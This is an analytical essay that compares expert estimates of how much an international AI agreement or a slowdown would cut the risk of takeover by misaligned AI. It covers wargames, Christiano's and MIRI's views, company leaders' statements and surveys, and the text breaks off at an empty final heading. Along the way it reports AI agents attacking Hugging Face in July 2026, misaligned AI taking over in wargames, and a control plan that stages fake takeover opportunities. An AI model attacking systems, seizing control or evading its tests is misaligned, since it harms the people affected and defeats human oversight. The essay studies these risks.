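The games are more informative about how people behave under pressure. In one, the AI systems of several companies warned that they could not safely align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster. In a game that began with an agreement, governments limited the computing power for AI development but could not see what developers used it for, so they made the limits very tight. This left few people able to work with the systems and ruled out automated alignment research. After a couple of years they had learned little. A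 new administration then lifted the limits, development sped up and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalled a similar outcome happening about twice.

In another game, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. That outcome might well count as a "total catastrophe", though Lifland's figures for misaligned takeover would not include it.

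### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, raised another objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Companies would keep building data centres during the agreement, so if it collapsed, they could race with far more computing power than they had when it began. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a problem and says the increase could be tenfold or even a hundredfold, which would make AI progress much faster than if there had been no deal.

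This is why the plan includes ways to destroy the new capacity. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or could build its new data centres within its rival's reach. The scenario puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither side would have to bomb the other's territory. Kokotajlo thinks a breakdown would then leave the world no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and perhaps somewhat better off, because researchers would have learned more in the meantime. But he also finds it very plausible that governments will fail to agree on who can destroy what.

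An alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. If the agreement broke down, developers would need years to build the missing data centres. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers this version and thinks it could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years by itself. But better algorithms, unlike data centres, cannot be switched off once they are public. Another commenter, like Rendall and colleagues, expects better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware.

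A breakdown is not a remote possibility. In discussion with readers, a member of the team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded by 2040 at about 50%. Let b be the risk of total catastrophe when that happens, and suppose that there is no risk at all when the agreement holds. An overall risk of 15% then requires:

0.5 × b = 15%, so b = 30%

Any risk under a lasting agreement would make b smaller. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover in a race at 90%, and research that left the world only "somewhat better" off would hardly bring that down to 30%. The gap narrows if many of the degraded agreements still slow development, or if many takeovers fall short of total catastrophe. Otherwise, his 15% is too low to fit his other views. By the same calculation, Lifland's 28% allows a higher risk after a breakdown, up to 56%.

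Fear that an agreement would break down is also the main reason the team prefers Plan A to a full shutdown, Plan S. Under Plan S, researchers would have weaker AI systems to study and to help them, so they would have made less progress on alignment if development resumed. Secret projects would also gradually catch up with the paused public ones. Even so, the AI Futures Project says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", and Kokotajlo might change his mind if he came to believe such agreements could last for decades. Hamamoto's table has no estimate of takeover risk for Plan S, so it lacks the clearest contrast with a race.

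### Whether the scenario is too optimistic

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls Plan A a wish list. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised the team during the writing, described the scenario in *Selective optimism* as an optimistic forecast and objected that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which the authors included for realism.

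In reply, Larsen pointed to a supplement that lists the assumptions. Kokotajlo said everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, though he admitted the team could have made this clearer.

Ngo's point matters for the 15% because a policy can go much worse than the story told about it. In the story, regulators recognise the limits of their methods in time, and several governments cooperate through a decade of upheaval. Anyone who pictures those events when estimating the risk "under Plan A" is likely to give too low a number. Kokotajlo said that people would probably solve alignment if they carried out the plan "really well". The objection applies less to Lifland's estimates, because he tried to cover good and bad versions of each plan. This may be one reason his estimates are higher.

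Ngo would also prefer people to hand over power to AI systems more slowly than they do in the scenario, which suggests that he sees avoidable risk even in its happy ending. He expects AI progress to generalise less readily and change the economy more slowly than the authors expect, and he questions how much the United States and China are racing. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct misaligned systems even without an agreement, and the authors' estimates for Plan D would be too high.

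## Other researchers: from a tenfold reduction to no benefit

Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that a deal with China would lower the risk of takeover but disagree about how much. Other researchers' views range from a tenfold reduction to no benefit, and some think a pause would do harm. Most of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is.

### Christiano's tenfold reduction

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind modern chatbots. His *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) discusses policies in which an AI company says in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what protection each one requires and when it would have to stop. He wrote that a very good policy of this kind, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk.

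Christiano's tenfold figure applies to well-run international regulation that can force a pause, although it sounds like a claim about voluntary promises by companies. When a reader challenged it, he said he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". He also had in mind export controls on countries that stayed out, and a good deal of political will, though less than a global moratorium would need.

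Christiano expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe. Developers would then either manage the danger or stop, possibly for many years. He said the tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting such evidence in time, and that the safety standards would have to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases that were unsafe. Missing a tenth of the dangerous cases would leave a tenth of the risk if people averted a catastrophe in all the others. If they averted one in only 80% of the others, 28% of the risk would remain, a less than fourfold reduction. Christiano worried most about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, and the tenfold figure is based on the assumption that they would.

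The tenfold reduction also doesn't apply to every risk counted in p(doom). In 2023 Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The 46% included a 15% chance of failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments, which he did not think a scaling policy could address. If regulation cut the 22% tenfold and left the other risks unchanged, the total would fall from 46% to about 26%, which is less than a twofold reduction.

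Christiano came closer to a paired estimate in an exchange with readers that year. He gave a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it, against 15% given the efforts he expected. The odds ratio is about 6. Both numbers concern the same event, which makes them easier to compare than most. But they are conditioned on effort rather than on a race, and companies could race while making some effort on safety. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, and he told readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure.

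Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested a similar ratio in 2023, after giving a talk about a company that is close to building transformative AI and has dangerous rivals close behind. The company would use AI to help people check other AI systems' work, and would stage fake takeover opportunities to see whether a system took them. Shlegeris put the risk of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed a plan like this and deployed transformative AI within ten years. That is close to the 20% his colleague Greenblatt later gave for a company that uses a short lead well.

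Shlegeris called this level of risk unacceptable. He thought it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to reduce it to 1%, partly by automating research over a decade instead of a year. However, the 1% was a target, and he thought companies would probably do something riskier than his plan.

### A reduction from 60% to 50%

The reader who challenged Christiano's tenfold claim called it "wild". This reader thought that outcomes depended largely on how hard alignment happened to be, and that the effort required was probably outside the range people would make in fairly normal circumstances, in which case a pause of a few years would make little difference. Allowing for the difficulty of enforcement, the reader forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5.

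Christiano replied that a world that had paused a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would not be normal. He thought the most careful developers in such a world might put in about a thousand times as much effort as the least careful. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that, if alignment remained unsolved, governments could hold off on AI for many years, long enough for other technologies or institutions to change the situation.

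The reader first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5% of the risk, then raised this to about 20%. Christiano strongly disagreed with such a low figure. Neither had data on how hard alignment was likely to be, and the reader asked whether anyone knew of any. In March 2026 the reader withdrew the treaty forecast, so it is no longer evidence of what anyone believes. The reasoning is still useful to anyone who thinks alignment is either easy or extremely hard.

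### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that reducing this risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

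Two months later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and that it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. According to the introduction to his Hinton Lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks the chance of takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

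The one-year and coin-flip figures are roughly consistent. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. If about half of those cases ended in takeover, the one-year risk at full speed would be about 17%. The coin-flip figure is also close to his 2023 estimate of 50%, so his view of the worst case seems to have changed much less than his view of how soon it could arrive.

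None of these statements includes an estimate of how much an agreement would reduce the risk, so they neither confirm nor replace the tenfold figure. According to the same introduction, he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. This is compatible with very good responses reducing the risk tenfold, but it suggests that he doesn't expect governments to respond that effectively.

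Christiano argues for slowing down now partly because of the risk of theft. If a company builds a dangerous system and then delays its release, spies may steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then lose its lead when it most needed the time. He therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If he is right, companies that race now and plan to use their lead to slow down later will have less time than the size of the lead suggests.

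His verbal descriptions are harder to interpret. In Toronto in November he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In September he had put the three-year risk at 15%. His estimate may have risen in between, but a listener could easily take "high" to mean well above 50%.

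### Why some researchers want a halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If they are right, it matters little which country builds it. A friendlier race, or one slow enough to allow two more years of safety work, would still end in catastrophe unless it gave people time to find very different methods.

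Four of the institute's researchers have proposed a treaty that would stop the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

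The treaty would also prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes about 240 times as much computation (3⁵ = 243). A limit on computation alone would therefore gradually stop working, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

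Scher and colleagues expect much less from weaker measures. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about unilateral action because he thinks slower American progress would slow China too.

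The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues is less absolute than the book. They say a pause of around five years might reduce risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be enough. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone could therefore support their treaty while thinking a catastrophe was unlikely.

For someone who does think catastrophe is nearly certain, the benefit of coordination depends on what the agreement requires. Such a person might put the risk at 95% in a race and 90% under an agreement that only slowed the race. Suppose they also thought a halt had a 60% chance of lasting until researchers solved alignment, after which the risk would be 10%, and would otherwise collapse into a race. The overall risk under a halt would then be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95%, or 44%. They would expect a slowdown to reduce the risk by 5 percentage points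 and a halt to reduce it by 51.

Even people who favour a halt disagree about whether it has to last that long. One critic of the treaty proposal agreed that decades might be necessary but objected to treating them as a requirement. The critic worried that a halt would also slow alignment research by limiting researchers' access to computing power and capable AI systems. The AI Futures Project has the same concern about Plan S.

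A supporter of the treaty answered that the international body could give researchers more computing power when they showed they needed it. Another thought that existing systems could speed up research a great deal, and that developers would probably have reached the limit of what was safe by the time any treaty took effect. In that case, halting a little later to get better research assistants would mean building systems too dangerous to use.

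Scher and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on automated alignment research. Early AI researchers may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Kokotajlo's hopes for Plan A depend on a level of ability in between, at which AIs are capable enough to do the research but less dangerous. If that level doesn't exist, or developers pass through it too quickly to notice, a managed slowdown loses most of its advantage over a race.

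### Why others think the risk is already low

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. On that estimate, the alignment research that an agreement made possible could lower the risk of extinction by at most 8 percentage points. The research could also prevent takeovers that people survive, which his figure does not count.

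Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025. He thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so in his view they understand human values fairly well before developers try to teach them any. He also expects that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake. Because new models are expensive and only somewhat better than the last ones, he thinks no single model would suddenly become powerful enough to take over.

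That argument depends on progress staying gradual. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could make more progress on algorithms than they have in nearly a decade. They would have far fewer chances to learn from one generation of AI systems before the next arrived. Garriga-Alonso's reasoning could therefore be correct about a moderately competitive industry but wrong about an all-out race in which AI systems did the research.

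Good behaviour in current models doesn't settle the question either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) also considered most current language models pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones.

Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso expressed these views before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso could reply that people survived this failure and can learn from it. That reply works only if developers fix the cause before they build much stronger systems, and a race makes that harder.

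### How a pause could backfire

The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose has argued that a pause would probably do more harm than good. A common argument for this view is that limits on training would not stop factories from making chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year while governments cap the size of training runs for three years. When the cap ends, developers can immediately use eight times as much computing power. If the largest runs would normally grow fourfold a year, that jump equals 18 months of growth. People would have little chance to study the systems in between, which are the most useful for finding problems before they become dangerous.

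Christiano acknowledged this danger in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that pausing large training runs only in the West, without limiting new hardware, would have ambiguous effects on the risk of catastrophe. Countries with laxer rules might take over the work, and developers could progress faster later because they would have more chips.

Holden Karnofsky, who also supported scaling policies, had a similar concern about a partial pause that let hardware improve and then ended. In *We're not ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if developers built advanced AI relatively soon, on roughly the trajectory of the time. He was seriously worried, but his range is compatible with almost any view about how much a pause would help.

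The usual reply is to limit the hardware as well. Christiano thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce risk more than scaling policies would if it included a moratorium on making some types of chips. He also suggested that governments could limit how fast the computing power behind the leading models grew, so that developers could never increase it by a large amount at once. *AI 2040* proposes destroying new data centres if the agreement fails, which is an answer to Davidson's version of the same objection.

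Scher and colleagues would let chips continue to exist under inspection, and they accept the risk that a country could break the treaty and build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. But dismantling them would also deprive people of AI systems that are already useful, which would make it much harder to get countries to agree.

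The objection is most persuasive to people who already think the risk from AI is low. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% without a pause, 3% if development resumes gradually after a pause, and 15% if it resumes with a jump. A pause would then increase the overall risk if the chance of a jump was more than one in six. Someone who expected a pause to cut the risk from 60% to 30% could accept a much larger chance of a jump.

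### Opposite reasons for a small effect

A simple model shows how optimists and pessimists can agree that racing makes little difference. In this model, a catastrophe happens if developers fail to solve alignment, and they solve it if they put in enough effort. A race reduces their effort, so it changes the outcome only when the problem is too hard to solve in a race but easy enough to solve with coordination. The probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

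| View of alignment | Solved even in a race | Solved only with coordination | Not solved either way | Risk in a race | Risk with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy | 95% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Very uncertain | 40% | 45% | 15% | 60% | 15% |
| Probably too hard | 2% | 3% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The optimist and the pessimist both think coordination would lower the risk by 3 percentage points, and the odds ratio is about 2.6 for each of them. The uncertain person expects a drop of 45 points, with an odds ratio of 8.5. If a survey asked only how many percentage points a treaty would take off the risk, the optimist and the pessimist would give the same answer, although the optimist thinks developers will probably succeed and the pessimist expects almost everyone to die.

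In relative terms, however, coordination removes 60% of the optimist's risk but only 3% of the pessimist's. An optimist could therefore accept something like Christiano's tenfold reduction without thinking a treaty is worth its drawbacks, because cutting a risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by less than one percentage point.

The model assumes that extra effort never does harm, so it leaves out the possibility that a pause backfires. It also treats coordination as a fixed amount of effort. A halt lasting decades would move some of the pessimist's 95% into the middle column, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss a slower race and still want an agreement.

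New evidence about alignment could convince both the optimist and the pessimist that racing matters more than they thought. If current methods began to fail on stronger systems and the failures took years to fix, the optimist would have to accept that alignment depends on having time in more cases. The pessimist would move towards the same view if alignment methods succeeded, slowly and at great expense, on systems more capable than any human.

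## What the heads of AI companies have said

Kokotajlo and Christiano have said, at least roughly, how much a race matters to the risk, but the heads of the leading AI companies have not. Some have given a single probability of catastrophe, and in 2026 several said that development should slow down. None appears to have given separate probabilities with and without a race.

### Their estimates

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave his most often quoted estimate at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those figures leave no chance of an outcome in between, so he probably meant them loosely. Axios took the question to be about the destruction of humanity, but his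 answer could also cover a dictatorship or an engineered pandemic.

*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% and that of Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as 10% to 20%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Musk's estimate as the chance that AI destroys the world. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, Musk said the result would most likely be good, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

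Sam Altman of OpenAI has declined to give a number. On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He answered "very low" and refused to offer even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). On 11 September he told Shontell that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, but the 10% figure came from the question. According to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year*, Altman said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and that companies must not take the risk "whether it's 10 or eight or six". He also said that OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk of this kind.

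Other leaders have described the risk without giving numbers. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew. If rallying includes slowing down, his view implies that the risk would be higher in a race that nobody was willing to stop.

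The most specific recent figure comes from someone below the chief executives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. This estimate covers a narrower event than Amodei's and has a time limit, but it gives only a lower bound. Like Amodei's and Musk's figures, it is not conditional on whether companies race.

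### The calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that agents with similar goals but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

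Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. In his view, the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them about aligning dangerous systems. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. This is close to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that time is more valuable once there are useful systems to study.

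His plan has three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

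The plan doesn't specify how much of the extra year or two would come from the second step and how much from the third. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The first two steps alone would look something like Plan C+ in *AI 2040*. All three, if they worked, would be closer to Plan A, which carries about half the risk of takeover on Lifland's estimates.

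His competitors responded warmly and briefly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to a particular policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Two days after his first response, Altman wrote that slowing down did not mean stopping, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)*. Someone could support "pacing" in this sense and want a delay of three months or of three years.

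Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" on 6 September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* reports his view that no company has solved alignment well enough to justify developing AI at maximum speed. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions were required. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he favours combining more alignment work with a coordinated slowdown, and that he thinks voluntary safety frameworks may have to become mandatory standards.

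Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These reactions make coordination look less likely, but they are not direct evidence of how much it would reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

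The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China free to continue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asked Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and added that Amodei's essay never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Amodei's answer about a universal pause would be useful here even without a numerical estimate. He could oppose one because of the lost benefits and still think it was the safest option, but if he opposed it because he thought it would make alignment harder, he would be disagreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares about the risk itself.

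### A direction without a size

Amodei's "greatly reduce" is the closest any of these leaders has come to saying how much a slowdown would help, but most people would use the phrase for either a halving of the risk or a cut to a tenth. If, for illustration, his 25% is the risk on the current path, halving it would leave 12.5%, an odds ratio of 2.3, and cutting it to a tenth would leave 2.5%, an odds ratio of 13.

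The November essay allows another estimate of the size of the race's effect. In it, Amodei says that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If "very small" meant 1% and he still put the overall risk at 25%, the risk given the wrong choices would be 33% if he thought the right choices were 25% likely, and 49% if he thought they were 50% likely. But he has never stated these probabilities, and he gave the 25% estimate and wrote the essay 14 months apart. The choices he lists also include how carefully developers train a model and how well they can see what it is doing, as well as how fast they move. As with Greenblatt's plans, even a reliable gap between 1% and 49% would therefore overstate what ending the race would achieve.

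Altman's position is harder to convert into a figure, because he sees a danger in having too few competitors. He has said that AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of the future to AI systems, or if one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he thinks it is much better for the world to have several competing AI projects. They need not race, since they can compete on products while observing common limits on speed. But a slowdown that left a single company in charge could reduce the risk of losing control to AI and increase the risk of one company becoming too powerful.

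### How far to trust them

All these people have money and reputations at stake, but it isn't obvious which way this would bias their estimates. A company that wants customers, investors and lenient regulators has reason to say its products are safe. It may also gain from saying they are dangerous, because a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how people interpreted the warning from Anthropic's alignment team, which came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Some thought the warning was a disastrous gaffe, and others thought it was calculated fear marketing. Those explanations assume opposite effects on the share price, so readers can't tell from the share sale whether to adjust the 10% up or down.

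Chief executives' need to justify taking part probably has a more predictable effect on their estimates. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by showing that good practices are possible and recruiting people who care about them. That argument works only if the risk depends on how developers behave and safe development is achievable. Someone who put the risk at 95% however developers behaved would find it very hard to run an AI company, and probably would never have started one. The lack of such estimates among chief executives is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei acknowledges the main drawback of his strategy, which is that a leading company also speeds up everyone else.

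Their commercial interests also affect what they say about slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and a joint slowdown could help them keep that lead, while a halt lasting decades would destroy much of their business. They could therefore be expected to overstate the benefits of a moderate slowdown and understate those of stopping. Altman was aware of this suspicion when he said in July, before Amodei's essay, that the industry might have to slow down and that the hard part would be doing so without it looking like regulatory capture or collusion.

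Some of their actions were expensive, which makes their warnings more credible. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for about two weeks in August, and Altman said in September that safety came first, so the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. The second decision is less persuasive because OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when shares in Musk's SpaceX were falling after their market debut. Anthropic kept preparing its share sale while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

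Company leaders also know things that outside forecasters don't. They see how new models behave months before the public does, and they hear about failures that may never be published. Pachocki, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, based his expectation that AI progress could continue into recursive self-improvement on "internal results". This knowledge is a good reason to take leaders seriously about how fast AI is improving and how often it misbehaves. It helps them much less in judging whether China would keep to an agreement or whether two more years would be enough to solve alignment, and the effect of coordination depends mostly on questions like these.

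Coxon had some of the same inside knowledge and gave up his job before accusing his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, does not run an AI company and puts the risk of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Marketing therefore probably does not explain all of the executives' concern. Neither man's warning includes an estimate of how much safer people would be if the companies stopped racing.

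## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

Many more people have answered survey and forecasting questions about AI catastrophe than have said how much a race affects the risk. Almost all of them gave a single probability, not separate ones with and without a race. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has also asked what speed of progress would be best for humanity, but the answers are preferences, not probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has collected probabilities for pairs of scenarios, but the scenarios in each pair differ in something other than whether there is a race.

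### What AI researchers estimate

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In total, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each question went to a different random group.

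| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control comes closest to takeover by misaligned AI. None of the three questions mentions a race or a treaty, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about what companies and governments would do. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* noted that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or restricting the technology. Such a forecast does not imply that regulation is unnecessary.

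AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about AI advances had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. According to Hanania's post, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

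Respondents' estimates changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. Across the three questions, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a shift of four or five percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points.

Both surveys probably contain too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of these companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts,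 and many came from safety teams, so their answers can't be used to correct the surveys' average.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey than the one by AI Impacts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates of them. What they learned may have worried them, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

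### What speed people would prefer

In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion was split both times.

| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |
| *of which much slower* | *5%* | *9%* |
| The current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster than now | 38% | 34% |

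The group that wanted slower progress did not grow between the two surveys, but more of its members wanted a large slowdown.

AI Impacts told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", so the slower option resembled a well-enforced agreement more than a unilateral slowdown. Even so, only about a third of researchers chose it.

This is weak evidence that the other two-thirds thought an agreement would leave the risk of takeover unchanged. The question was about humanity's future as a whole, so someone who hoped AI would cure diseases could prefer faster progress while accepting that it made takeover more likely. Someone else could want a slowdown to protect jobs. The question also covered the five years after each survey, which many respondents may have considered too early for the decisive work on alignment.

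Researchers may have become more cautious since then. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October 2026. Almost 40% wanted the most advanced AI developed more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Because the sample is small, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points even if the sample was random. Researchers could also have interpreted "plausible" differently, with one taking it to mean a 2% chance and another a 40% chance.

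The public leans more clearly towards slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When asked to choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

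That choice assumes that safety and staying ahead conflict. Public First asked about them separately in a six-country poll for Politico the same month. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 supported a pause in developing more powerful AI. Almost half of his voters also said the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Someone could consistently hold both views by wanting a pause that included China. The separate questions don't show how many Trump voters were thinking of such a pause, or how much safer they thought it would make them.

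### How wording changes the answers

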